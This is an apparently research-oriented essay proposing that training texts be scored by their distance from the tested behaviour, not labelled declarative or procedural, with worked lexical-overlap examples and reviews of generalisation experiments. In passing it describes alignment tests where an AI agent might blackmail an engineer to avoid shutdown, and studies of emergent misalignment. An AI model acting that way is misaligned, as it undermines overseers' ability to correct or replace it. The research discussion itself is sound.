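# Measuring how far training text lies from the tested behaviour, instead of labelling it declarative or procedural

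## The declarative–procedural split and the case for measuring distance instead

Researchers who study how large language models generalise from training text often sort that text into two kinds. Declarative text states something, such as that an AI assistant should not blackmail anyone. Procedural text demonstrates a behaviour, such as a conversation in which an assistant passes up a chance to blackmail someone. Experiments test which kind changes a model's behaviour more widely. An alternative is to drop the labels and score each training text by its distance from the test, meaning how little it resembles the inputs and outputs that researchers use to measure the behaviour.

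### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training the text itself supplies the right answer, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a text of $N$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_N$, the average loss is

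$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} -\ln p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

where $w_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $w_i$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that fix its predictions. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the loss a little on the texts at hand.

Most of this happens in pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. Finetuning continues the training on a much smaller set of texts that the developer has picked for a purpose, often chat transcripts between a user and an assistant. Developers usually keep the next-token loss for chats but restrict it to the assistant's replies. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new model architecture,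 sets out both versions of the loss. Its finetuning loss counts tokens in the assistant's reply and skips those from the user, the system prompt or a tool. The model still conditions its prediction of the reply on the skipped tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loss is restricted because the model should learn to answer questions, and loss on the question would waste training signal on predicting what users type.

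Developers can finetune a model on documents instead of chats. In synthetic document finetuning, they train it on machine-written articles, stories or reports that resemble ordinary pretraining documents, and they typically compute the loss on the whole text.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

The clearest definitions come from *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), which finetuned a chat model on descriptions and demonstrations together. A description states something about the tested behaviour, and a demonstration shows an input followed by the behaviour itself. In the paper's demonstrations, the input is a user's question and the behaviour is the reply that the model should imitate. Questions about an ailing body part, such as an infected ear, get a refusal that begins with "Sorry", and questions about a damaged object, such as a broken chair, get advice that begins with "Sure".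 In the descriptions, the prompt is empty and the text to predict is a statement about the model's outputs, for instance that it should answer questions about a certain body part.

Training on a description of a behaviour can lead a model to produce that behaviour, even without demonstrations. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on facts about invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The training set contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The test prompt asked how Pangolin would respond to an ordinary question in English, and the model passed if it replied in German. Models failed when each fact appeared in only one wording. They began to succeed once the researchers added hundreds of paraphrases, and larger models did better.

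The labels matter in practice because no developer can write an example for every situation an AI system will meet, and a set of examples may fit several lessons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, finetuned two copies of a model on the same chats, in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The chats alone did not establish why. Before this finetuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained such preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

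Two studies disagree on whether a model taught by statements behaves well in new situations more often than a model taught by examples that resemble the tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report their impression from training Anthropic's Claude models that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* suggests the opposite. Finetuning on conversations that voice liberal or conservative views affected a later task on gender bias, whereas finetuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behaviour on later tasks. However, the conversations and documents differed in topic as well as format, and neither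 experiment used the same tests as the Claude experiments. The disagreement may therefore have little to do with the difference between statements and examples.

### Objections to the labels

Descriptions and demonstrations both reach the model as unlabelled token sequences, and both change its parameters through the same next-token loss. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) gives two losses for models that learn to run small programs, which apply the same formula to different target text. The "declarative loss" is $-\log p_\theta(s\mid c)$, where $s$ is the source code of a program and $c$ is a pointer to it, such as its name. The "execution loss" is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid c,x)$, where $x$ is an input to the program and $y$ is the solution, which ends in the program's output.

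When chat training restricts the loss to replies, an experiment that puts its descriptions in documents and its demonstrations in chats also changes which tokens count toward the loss. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical training in Bangla, used identical masking in both conditions so that a difference in masking would not be confounded with the difference in teaching it was designed to isolate. But experimenters can set the masking independently of whether the text is labelled declarative or procedural.

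A shared loss does not prove that descriptions and demonstrations have equal effects, since the same loss also applies to texts as different as poetry and tax law. Cook and colleagues argue that making an instruction more probable does not by itself teach a model to carry it out, and that the rest of the training data has to link the instruction to the behaviour. But the shared loss does rule out explaining a difference in effect by two separate kinds of learning signal. Any difference has to come from the tokens and from what the model has already learned about similar tokens. One obvious possible explanation is how closely the text resembles the test.

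Papers also apply the labels differently. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents that influenced a model's answers to mathematical questions. They would count a short Python function for the slope of a line through two points as procedural knowledge, because their term covers general descriptions of a method as well as applications of it. Cook and colleagues would call the same function declarative, because it specifies a behaviour without showing it on a concrete input. Laura Ruis is an author of both papers, and the later one cites the earlier one's code documents as a sign of what declarative data can do. For Meinke and Evans, procedural data are examples to imitate. The slope function fits neither of their categories well, since it is neither a reply to a user nor a statement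 about the model.

Other papers depart further from these uses. Berglund and colleagues use "procedural knowledge" to mean an ability, such as answering in German, rather than a kind of text. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural data" for the output of simple algorithms, such as short sequences of balanced brackets. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment, traces the two terms to the psychologist John Anderson's 1983 work on knowing that and knowing how, but describes text in general as a declarative medium. By that definition, every demonstration in the experiments above would be declarative. Pooling results on "declarative data" across these papers therefore means combining experiments on different materials.

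The worst difficulty for experimental design is that the description is usually also the text that looks least like the test. Meinke and Evans tested their model with chat questions about body parts and objects held out of the demonstrations, plus slight rewordings. A demonstration about an ear differs from a test question about a hip by a few words. A description of how the model treats hips shares the word "hip" with the question but has neither its form nor the form of the reply. In the hardest version of the Pangolin experiment, the prompt named only the fictitious company behind the chatbot, so the sentence about answering in German shared no keyword with it. Berglund and colleagues designed it this way because they were studying whether a model can use information that the prompt does not point to directly. But the label and the distance then change together, so either could have caused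 a difference in results.

Of the four combinations of label and distance, most designs include only near demonstrations and far descriptions. Kutasov and colleagues happened to include a third, far demonstrations. Their tests put an AI agent in a dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. One of their training sets consisted of chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These chats contain replies to imitate but lie far from the tests, and they still worked as well as a much larger training set that copied the tests' structure. The fourth combination is a description worded almost like a test item, which would be easy to write. For example, a paragraph could state that an email agent which learns it will be replaced does not threaten the engineer responsible. If such a paragraph changed behaviour only in cases very like the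 one it mentions, the advantage that some studies report for descriptions would start to look like an effect of distance.

### The circularity argument and the reply to it

A further argument against the labels concerns their definition. It runs as follows.

1. A researcher wants to know whether declarative texts transfer more widely than procedural ones, where transfer means the change in tested behaviour that comes from adding a text to the training set.
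2. To find out, the researcher has to sort the texts, and sorts them by function: a text is declarative if it gives the model a general principle that the model can apply in many situations.
3. Whether a text gave *the model* such a principle is not visible on the page. A human reader may find a principle in a text from which the model learned only a phrase.
4. The evidence that the model took up the principle is that its behaviour changed in many situations, which is to say that the text transferred widely.
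5. Texts that transfer widely therefore count as declarative, and texts that do not transfer widely do not.
6. The finding that declarative texts transfer widely now follows from the sorting rule, and no experiment could have contradicted it.

None of the definitions quoted so far commits this error outright, but the risk is greater when someone explains a surprising result. The advice chats from the Claude experiments have the form of demonstrations, yet they transferred as well as the best descriptions. Calling them declarative because they taught reasons would be fitting the label to the result if the only evidence were that they transferred. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the chats worked by teaching ethical reasoning, but they treated this as a hypothesis and went on to train on documents that state the reasoning directly, an experiment that could have failed.

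If researchers label texts by surface form before training, the claim that descriptions transfer more widely can turn out false, so it is not true by definition. A text is a description if its sentences are indicative statements, or if it is not a chat, and a demonstration if it consists of a user's message and an assistant's reply. A short script could do the sorting. Meinke and Evans label their data this way, and their descriptions had a systematic but small effect.

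The reply defeats the charge of circularity, but different surface rules sort the same text differently. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on declarative facts about invented chatbots, including Pangolin, but wrote those facts as questions and answers and formatted them as user and assistant messages. These texts are descriptions if sorted by content but demonstrations if sorted by chat format. Sorting by grammatical mood raises a similar problem for the material of Cook and colleagues, whose "declarative" texts include instructions and Python code. A researcher therefore has to choose one rule, state it, and interpret the result as specific to that rule.

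When the test is a chat, sorting training texts by whether they are chats is already a crude, two-valued measure of distance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show how much format can matter in emergent misalignment, where finetuning on a narrow set of harmful texts, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They rewrote training sets from requests for advice into requests for code, or the reverse, and kept the content the same. The advice format, which is closer to the ordinary questions of the test, produced far more misaligned answers, and switching from advice to code lowered the rate by 52.5% on average. Someone who labelled texts declarative or procedural by surface form alone would attribute such a difference to whether the texts were statements or examples.

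### Distance in place of the labels

Researchers can give each training text a graded distance from each test item instead of a declarative or procedural label. A test item is one input together with the output whose probability or quality the researcher measures. Three measures are available. Lexical overlap counts the words or word sequences that the training text shares with the test item. Embedding similarity compares the vectors that a separate model assigns to the two texts, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Influence estimates how much the model's loss on the test item would change if the researcher removed the training text or gave it more weight.

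Measuring distance is an approach assembled from existing work, and it has no single author. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about another pair of labels, "in distribution" and "out of distribution", which separate tests drawn from the same source as the training data from all other tests. It argues that this division is too broad to be useful, because generalisation depends on how far a test lies from the training data and in which respects. For example, a network that has seen forks with three to five tines may fail on one with six, even if the material, shape and lighting are all familiar.

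Berglund and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning, their central notion, by the relation between a prompt and a training document. The document must influence the model's output, and its relation to the prompt must take real understanding to notice. They add that almost everything a language model does fits this definition to some extent, which makes out-of-context reasoning a matter of degree. They also say that human experts can grasp the relation but that older text-embedding systems such as word2vec and BERT cannot fully capture it. A document related to the prompt in this way would score as distant by shared words, and perhaps by embeddings, yet still have high influence, so the choice of measure could decide a study's outcome.

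Li, Dai and colleagues have already used a graded distance to predict behaviour. Before finetuning a model, they recorded its internal activations on the training prompts and the evaluation prompts, and measured how far each evaluation prompt lay from the average of the training prompts. The nearer a prompt was to that average, the worse the finetuned model behaved on it. Across twelve combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. For the same models before finetuning, it was close to zero. However, they correlated averages over small groups of prompts, which removes much of the noise. Their design also holds the training set fixed and varies the test, whereas a replacement for the labels has to compare one training text with another. Even in this design, distance alone did not predict how the answers would shift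 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or appended random tokens. To predict the shift, they had to fit a direction in activation space using the finetuned models' own scores.

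## Deciding which texts to compare and how to combine the scores

Every distance score compares two pieces of text, so a researcher first has to choose the pieces. The unit can be a sentence or a whole document, the comparison can use the test item's input or its output, and the training texts can come from the finetuning set alone or from pretraining as well. The comparisons give thousands of scores for each test item, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining them into one. Each of these choices can change which training texts look close.

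### A running example

One small example, adapted from Meinke and Evans's experiment, can illustrate every measure. The test input is "How can I deal with an ear that's infected?" The tested behaviour is giving advice, so the output to look for is a reply that begins with "Sure". There are three training texts.

| Training text | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Chair demonstration | "How can I deal with a chair that's broken?" | Advice that begins with "Sure" |
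| Elbow demonstration | "How can I deal with an elbow that's swollen?" | A refusal that begins with "Sorry" |
| Ear description | None | "Questions about an infected ear should be answered" |

The questions about the ear and the chair come from the paper. The elbow question uses a body part from the paper's list and follows one of its templates, but "swollen" and the wording of the description are made up for illustration. The paper's own descriptions name a body part without an ailment. The ear question is a demonstration in the paper but a test question here, as it would be in any training run that left the ear out of the demonstrations.

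### Input distance and output distance

The elbow question differs from the ear question in only two words, but the model learns to refuse it. A score based on inputs alone would rank the elbow demonstration closest to the test, so a researcher might expect it to encourage advice. In the original experiment, demonstrations like these had the opposite effect. On held-out questions, the model's median probability of starting with "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

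Averaging the input and output scores hides how they differ, because a text that scores 0.9 on input and 0.1 on output gets the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both. Input and output also have different roles in training. When the loss covers only the reply, training makes that reply more likely after that input. Input distance is therefore relevant to which inputs will produce the learned reply, and output distance to what the reply will be.

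Even two separate scores can mislead if the researcher picks the best input match and the best output match independently. In the example, the nearest input belongs to the elbow demonstration and the nearest output to the chair demonstration, so no single training text has both scores. It is safer to keep both scores for each training text, then add up input similarity separately for the texts that teach advice and the texts that teach refusal. High output similarity also doesn't show that two replies agree. A refusal to discuss ears may share more words with good advice about ears than advice about chairs does. Where the first word of the reply shows whether it is advice or a refusal, as it does here, checking that word is better than using any similarity score.

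The description is a statement with no input or reply, so it can't be matched with a chat half by half. The obvious solution is to compare the whole statement with the test input and then with the test output. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) similarly chose what to compare based on the format of the training text. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model with open data, for texts equivalent to benchmark questions. To search pretraining text, they split each item of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, into problem and solution. To search instruction data, which already pairs prompts with responses, they joined the two. Joining suits a search for copies, which match on both sides, but it would partly hide the refusal in the elbow demonstration.

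Research on contamination, meaning the presence of test material in training data, has long made the same distinction. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) separates test inputs that occur in a pretraining corpus with their labels from inputs that occur alone. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) creates both conditions by pretraining small models on corpora that contain either the test texts alone or the texts followed by the prompt and the right answer. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) adds guideline contamination, where the model has seen the instructions given to the human annotators who labelled the data. Such guidelines are close to descriptions because they state how to label an item, although detailed ones also include examples. The paper rates exposure to the labels themselves as the most harmful.

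### The length of the text unit

Comparing sentence by sentence works well for descriptions. It would find the statement about infected ears even if that statement were in the middle of a long article on medical chatbots. But splitting a demonstration into sentences separates the question from the reply, and a sentence such as "It should refuse" means little without the sentences around it. Comparing whole documents keeps the context, but one relevant sentence among hundreds of others can have little effect on the score. Many embedding models also have a maximum input length and cut off any text beyond it.

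One compromise is to cut texts into fixed windows, as Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) did in *LMD3*. They asked whether models do better on test questions that have many similar texts in the training data. They cut a pretraining corpus of about 134 million documents into windows of 50 words, each starting 40 words after the previous one, which produced about 3.5 billion windows. Because the windows overlap, any passage of up to eleven words falls whole inside at least one of them. The nine-word question about the ear would stay whole, though its reply might not be in the same window. Some short passages also fall in two windows, so they count twice in any score that adds up texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call their window length somewhat arbitrary and did not test others. They left their finetuning examples whole because these were already short.

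Scores for units of different lengths are hard to compare. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, built a written memory from chess lessons for a model whose parameters stayed fixed, and checked whether their 110 test questions overlapped with the lesson material. For each test question they took the best match by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The average was 0.389 against 174 practice questions generated from the lessons, but only 0.184 against 2,564 chunks of the lessons' subtitles, each up to 220 tokens long. The length of the chunks probably explains much of the gap. Even if a chunk with 120 distinct words contains all 20 distinct words of a question, the similarity is only 20/120, or about 0.17. On a different measure,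 which compares texts by patterns of words that tend to occur together, the practice questions and the chunks were almost equally close to the test questions, at 0.419 and 0.426.

Formatting can also distort scores. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that an exact copy has distance zero only if the researcher applies the same template and the same cuts to both texts. In Meinke and Evans's data, every demonstration opens with a system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant, while the descriptions have no system prompt. Including the prompt would bring every demonstration closer to every test question without changing the distances for the descriptions. There is a case for including it because it is also part of the model's input, but researchers should then report the scores both with and without it.

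### Finetuning set or pretraining corpus

When an experiment adds texts to a finetuning set, that set is the natural pool, and it is usually small enough to compare every training text with every test item. If all the finetuned models start from the same base model, they share whatever it learned earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues relied on this for the Qwen models, whose pretraining data they could not inspect.

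Earlier training still matters even with a shared starting point, because the model may have already trained on a test item that looks far from everything in the finetuning set. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and treated the other half as unseen. But one of Olmo 3's earlier training sets contained exact copies of about half of the benchmark, so the model had trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

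Searching pretraining text takes a lot of computation, so most researchers will have to sample it. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took two days on eight high-end processors. Sampling distorts the score of the best match more than the average score over all texts. If the full corpus contains 100 close copies of a test item, a random 1% sample misses all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the best-match score will then be far too low. The average over a random sample is noisy but unbiased.

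### One number per test item

Let $s_i$ be the similarity between training text $i$ and a test item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $d_i = 1 - s_i$ be the distance. With $n$ training texts, and with $s_{(1)}$ as the highest similarity, $s_{(2)}$ as the next highest and so on, three common ways to combine the scores are

$$\text{nearest neighbour} = \max_i s_i, \qquad \text{top-}k\text{ mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d_i^2/2h^2}$$

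The density formula is a kernel density estimate with a Gaussian kernel, but without the constant that would make it a true probability density. It counts every training text with a weight that is 1 at distance zero and falls toward 0 as distance grows. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts. Test item A has one near copy in the set, at distance 0.05. Test item B has no near copy, but 100 texts lie at distance 0.4 from it. For each item, all the other texts are at distance 0.9.

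| Score | Item A: one close copy | Item B: 100 moderately close texts | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.95 | 0.60 | A |
| Mean of the top 10 | 0.185 | 0.60 | B |
| Density, $h = 0.1$ | 0.00088 | 0.00003 | A |
| Density, $h = 0.5$ | 0.199 | 0.251 | B |

With the narrow bandwidth, the close copy has a weight of 0.88 and each moderately close text has a weight of only 0.0003, so a hundred of them add up to 0.03. With the wide bandwidth, the weights are 0.995 and 0.73, so the hundred texts add up to 73 and far outweigh the copy. The hundred texts start to outweigh the copy at a bandwidth of about 0.13. Both bandwidths in the table are realistic, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues mainly used 0.1 to detect test questions they had planted in a finetuning set, and 0.5 to study a pretraining corpus.

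A wide bandwidth also gives distant texts too much influence. At a bandwidth of 0.5, even a text at distance 0.9 has a weight of 0.2, so the 999 irrelevant texts supply more than 99% of item A's density. In a corpus of billions of windows, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that distant texts contributed so much that the effect of the close ones was lost. They therefore also computed a density from only the 1,000 nearest windows, which is in effect a weighted version of the top-$k$ mean.

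The nearest neighbour is the natural choice for finding copies, but it relies on a single comparison, which the similarity measure may get wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether the training texts with the most similar embeddings were equivalent to problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The closest text was equivalent for only 28.4% of the problems, while 75.9% had an equivalent among the hundred closest. A top-$k$ mean is less sensitive to one bad comparison, but if only one relevant text exists, a large $k$ dilutes its score with those of irrelevant texts, as happened to item A.

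It also matters whether the maximum runs over training texts or over test items. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming exercises to teach models unfamiliar code libraries. They compared problem statements with problem statements and solutions with solutions, kept each exercise's highest similarity to any test problem, and averaged these scores over the exercises. For one library and one generating model, the averages were 0.608 for problem statements and 0.680 for solutions. These averages measure how much the training set as a whole resembles the test, but not how well it covers each test item. If ten of the 20,000 exercises had been exact copies of one test problem, the average for problem statements would have risen by about 0.0002, while that problem's nearest-neighbour score would have risen to 1.

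### Recording the amount of text

A nearest-neighbour score is the same whether the training set contains one copy of a text or fifty. The density counts copies, but it also divides by the size of the training set, so doubling the set with irrelevant texts roughly halves a narrow-bandwidth density. Quantity matters to what models learn, as Berglund and colleagues found when they added paraphrases. Following that result, Meinke and Evans generated 200 phrasings of each description, but their training set had only 24 demonstrations in all. Comparing one elbow demonstration with one ear description would therefore misrepresent what their model read.

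Kirchenbauer and colleagues combine distance and amount into a number of "effective epochs", where an epoch is one pass through the training set. They add up the cosine similarities between a test question and the copies or paraphrases of it that they planted, then multiply by the number of passes. After two passes, an exact copy counts as 2 effective epochs, and adding three paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8 each would bring the total to 6.8. The sum only makes sense over texts already known to be relevant. Over the whole training set in the example above, item A's 999 irrelevant texts would contribute about 100 per pass, and its close copy less than 1. The formula also assumes that a model learns as much from two paraphrases with a similarity of 0.5 as from one exact copy. Recording distance and amount separately avoids building in that assumption, which an experiment ought to test.

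The amount depends on what the researcher counts. In one experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues included 500 reworded puzzles, four for each of 125 test items, in a set of 10,000 finetuning examples. The puzzles for any one item make up 0.04% of the set, but those for the whole benchmark make up 5%, and the higher figure is the relevant one if practice on one item helps with the others. The record should also include the number of passes and the number of tokens that count toward the loss, because a one-sentence refusal and a two-page article each count as one text.

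Researchers can also hold the amount of training text fixed. To find out whether their results depended on exercises that resembled the test, Zhang and colleagues trained one model without the most similar exercises, about 8% of the set, and another without the same number chosen at random. Comparing the two models let them separate the effect of losing similar exercises from the effect of having fewer exercises.

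## Measuring lexical overlap

Measuring lexical overlap requires only the texts and a rule for counting the words they share, not a trained model. The usual rules are Jaccard similarity, n-gram containment and BM25, a formula from search engines. They can give different results for which training text is closest to a test item, because they treat common words, word order and length differently.

### Jaccard similarity

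Jaccard similarity reduces each text to the set of its distinct words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For two such sets $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The score is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Dividing stops a long text from scoring highly just because it contains many words. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same vocabulary.

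If "that's" counts as one word, the test question about the infected ear has nine distinct words. It shares seven with the question about the elbow, and the two questions contain 11 distinct words between them, so the elbow demonstration scores 7/11, or 0.64. The chair demonstration shares one word fewer, because it has "a" where the other two questions have "an", and scores 6/12, or 0.50. The description shares only "an", "infected" and "ear" with the test question and scores 3/14, or 0.21.

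The elbow demonstration is therefore nearest in words, although it teaches the opposite of the tested behaviour, and the only text that mentions the ear is the farthest away. Almost all the overlap between the questions comes from their template, "How can I deal with". If a researcher first removes function words such as "how", "with", "an" and "that's", the description becomes the nearest, with a score of 2/5. The two demonstrations then score 1/5 each, because the only word they still share with the test question is "deal".

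### Word sequences and containment

Counting sequences of words instead of single words makes the score sensitive to order. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, used n-grams to find near-identical web pages, and defined a second score for cases where one text may lie inside another. If $S_n(A)$ is the set of n-grams in test item $A$ and $S_n(B)$ is the set in training text $B$, the containment of $A$ in $B$ is

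$$C_n(A,B)=\frac{|S_n(A)\cap S_n(B)|}{|S_n(A)|}$$

Containment has the same numerator as Jaccard similarity, but its denominator counts only the test item's n-grams, so extra material in the training text does not lower the score. A test question copied into the middle of a long article has a containment of 1, even if its Jaccard similarity with the article is low. But a long article also contains most of the common words, so single-word containment is high for almost any question, and containment should be computed with longer n-grams.

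The best length is a compromise. Broder notes that short n-grams can match even when the words come in a different order, while long ones are too sensitive to small edits, since changing one word alters up to $n$ of them. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), which measures how much of a song or book occurs verbatim in a corpus, starts at five words because shorter sequences often match by coincidence. *Tmax* (2026) follows a common convention in contamination checks and looks for matches of 13 tokens, which produces fewer spurious matches. But the ear question has only nine words, so a 13-word filter would miss even an exact copy of it. At five words, the question has five n-grams, of which two also occur in the elbow question, one in the chair question and none in the description, so the shared template still largely determines the overlap.

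Measuring overlap in both single words and word pairs can help distinguish near copies from texts that only share some vocabulary. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) checked how closely the test prompts for a safety filter resembled its training prompts. For each test prompt, they recorded the highest Jaccard similarity with any training prompt, first using single words without function words and then using word pairs with every word included. In one combination of datasets, the share of near copies, scoring at least 0.9, was 10.2% on single words and 8.8% on word pairs, while the share scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 fell from about 31% to 14%. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that most test prompts have low similarity to the training data. This is true of this combination too, but an average would have hidden the near copies.

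Comparing every pair of texts is too slow for a large corpus, so Broder proposed estimating their similarity from small samples. His method assigns a random number to every possible n-gram. The lowest-numbered n-gram in two texts combined is equally likely to be any of their n-grams, so the probability that it occurs in both texts is exactly their Jaccard similarity. The similarity can therefore be estimated by storing and comparing a small sample of the lowest numbers for each text. Broder judged 100 numbers per document reasonable. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a version of this method on 12.7 billion web documents, looking for pairs with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.80 or more, and removed 24% of the documents as near duplicates.

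### BM25

BM25 ranks documents by how well they match a search query. To use it as a distance score, a researcher treats the test item as the query $q$ and each training text as a document $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, $f_{t,d}$ is how often $t$ occurs in text $d$, $|d|$ is the length of $d$, and $L$ is the average text length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are typically 1.5 and 0.75, according to *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), which uses BM25 in a question-answering system for students.

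The logarithm gives rare words more weight, because sharing "infected" is better evidence of a connection than sharing "with". The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a text of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.5. The part containing $|d|/L$ corrects for length. Extra matches in a long text mean little if the text is just wordy, but they are better evidence of a connection if it covers more material. Setting $b$ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction) allows for both possibilities.

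Suppose the three texts from the running example belong to a training set of 1,000 texts of equal length. "Ear" and "infected" each occur in ten of the texts, and the other seven words of the test question each occur in half of them. The two rare words then have a weight of 4.56 each, and the seven common words have a weight of 0.69 each.

| Training text | Jaccard, all words | Jaccard, no function words | Jaccard, word pairs | BM25 |
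|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow demonstration | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4.9 |
| Chair demonstration | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| Ear description | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0 | 9.8 |

BM25 ranks the description first by a wide margin, but this depends on the rest of the training set. If the three texts were the whole set, "ear" would hardly be rarer than "how", and the elbow demonstration would come first with 3.2, against 2.5 for the description. BM25 scores also have no fixed maximum, so they are better for ranking training texts against one test item than for comparing scores across test items.

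No choice of weights solves the underlying problem. If the description said that questions about an infected ear should be *refused* instead of answered, every number in its row would stay the same, because neither word occurs in the test question.

### The effect of descriptions in Meinke and Evans's first experiment

Meinke and Evans paired demonstrations close to the tested behaviour with conflicting descriptions further from it, then tested how much of the descriptions' effect depended on shared keywords. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones, but few experiments have varied the shared words so directly.

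In the first experiment, Meinke and Evans finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open model, on demonstrations of refusals for body parts and advice for objects. Each run held out four of the 16 body parts and four of the 16 objects from the demonstrations. Descriptions covered these items instead, with the model supposed to give advice for two in each category and refuse for the other two, so some descriptions contradicted the pattern in the demonstrations. They repeated the procedure 20 times with different held-out items.

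They compared each model with one trained on the demonstrations alone. Let $D$ stand for the demonstrations and $S$ for the descriptions. For a question about item $x$, the effect is

$$s_x\left(\ln\frac{p_{D+S}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_{D+S}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p_{D}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_{D}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm is the log-odds of starting the reply with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", and the difference is the change from adding the descriptions. The sign $s_x$ is +1 if the descriptions of $x$ call for advice and −1 if they call for refusal, so a positive effect always means that the model moved toward the response the descriptions call for. With this sign, a general drift toward "Sure" would cancel out across the items. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

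The average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1% to 3% in the probability of answering "Sure", but 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to just under 2%. The model still refused almost every time, despite the many paraphrased statements that it should help, and even though no demonstration covered the body part in question. When Meinke and Evans added true statements about the items in the demonstrations, to show the model that descriptions were reliable, the effect was no larger, at 0.42 nats.

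### The teacher experiment as a rough distance curve

The second experiment used short profiles instead of chats so that Meinke and Evans could also train GPT-3 models, which were not chat models. A prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" led to a profile that began with "Male" or "Female", followed by a name, an age and a sentence about the teacher. In the 300 demonstrations, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The descriptions covered six countries absent from the demonstrations, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. According to the descriptions, almost all teachers were men in one country of each pair and women in the other. Meinke and Evans measured the effect as before, with "Female" and "Male" in place of "Sure" and "Sorry".

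A model might have learned only that a country's name tends to occur near the word "female". To test this, Meinke and Evans removed the keywords in several ways. They replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "men" and "women". They also wrote descriptions that named a country's largest cities instead of the country. Finally, they kept the original descriptions but asked about a teacher from the capital city.

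| Version | Keywords shared with the test | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wording | Country and gender word | 1.46 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| No gender words | Country | 1.06* | 0.37* | 0.35 |
| No country names | Gender word | 0.45* | 0.30* | 0.22 |
| Tested on capital cities | Gender word | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

*Effects in nats. An asterisk marks an average over four training runs instead of eight.*

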